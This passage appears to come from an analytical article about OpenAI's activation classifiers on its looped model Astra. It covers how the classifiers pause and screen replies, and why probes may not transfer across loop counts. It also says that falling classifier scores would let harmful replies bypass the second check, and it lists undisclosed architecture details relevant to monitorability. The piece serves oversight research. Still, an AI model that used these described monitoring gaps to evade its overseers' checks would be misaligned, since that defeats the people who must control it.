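OpenAI already runs detectors, which it calls activation classifiers, on Astra's internal states. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company has used them against cyber abuse since GPT-5.6. When the classifiers detect a pattern suggesting that Astra may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text being sent to the user. A separate check then determines whether to block or resume it. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

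If Astra does loop, these classifiers show that a company can use activation monitoring on a looped frontier model in production. They don't show that a probe works at a loop count it wasn't trained on, because OpenAI can train them on Astra in the same configuration it deploys. If the loop count never changes, each execution step has a fixed position, as in an ordinary model. OpenAI reports the performance of the whole layered system, so its results don't show how much the classifiers contribute.

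The design would tolerate a rise in the classifier's scores better than a fall. If a change in loop count raised all the scores, so that the classifier flagged 5% of harmless replies instead of 1%, users would see more pauses, but the second check could still let the replies through. If the scores fell, harmful replies might never reach that check. OpenAI partly guards against this by also screening conversations for biological and cyber topics with an updated version of an older classifier. Either classifier can send a conversation for closer review.

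These classifiers look for misuse, such as a user seeking help with an attack. OpenAI has another system to detect misbehaviour by the model itself in external use, which reads Astra's reasoning, actions and conversation. For internal work, OpenAI described a new monitoring process in August that starts with activation classifiers. OpenAI is still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the text, so it evidently doesn't regard the present classifiers as a replacement. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have explained publicly how it would adapt activation monitors to looped models.

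Even less is public about steering. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for high-risk users. This has a purpose similar to adding a refusal direction, but OpenAI describes it as a product of training and gives no sign that it involves adding a vector to the model's state. Outsiders can't test steering on Astra because they don't have its weights.

### What OpenAI would have to disclose

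Anyone who wanted to apply results from Ouro or Huginn to Astra would need several details that OpenAI does not appear to have published.

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which layers repeat, if any, and how often | Determines how many places share a layer number |
| Whether the loop count varies by token, customer or reasoning setting | A varying count would require separate tests of thresholds and steering strengths |
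| Whether each loop receives the prompt again | Affects whether the state settles and how long an edit lasts |
| Whether training applied a loss after every loop | May affect how much a probe can read in early loops |
| Where the activation classifiers read the state | Would show whether OpenAI monitors every loop or only some |

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* recommends that companies regularly report, with outside verification, how much reasoning their architectures allow that doesn't appear in the text. It proposes a measure based on Google DeepMind's concept of opaque serial depth. A verified figure would be more informative than Pachocki's comparison with a model of unknown depth, but it would fill in little of the table, because designs with the same depth can loop their layers in very different ways. According to Kahn, Pachocki has said OpenAI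 will share more about Astra's architecture.
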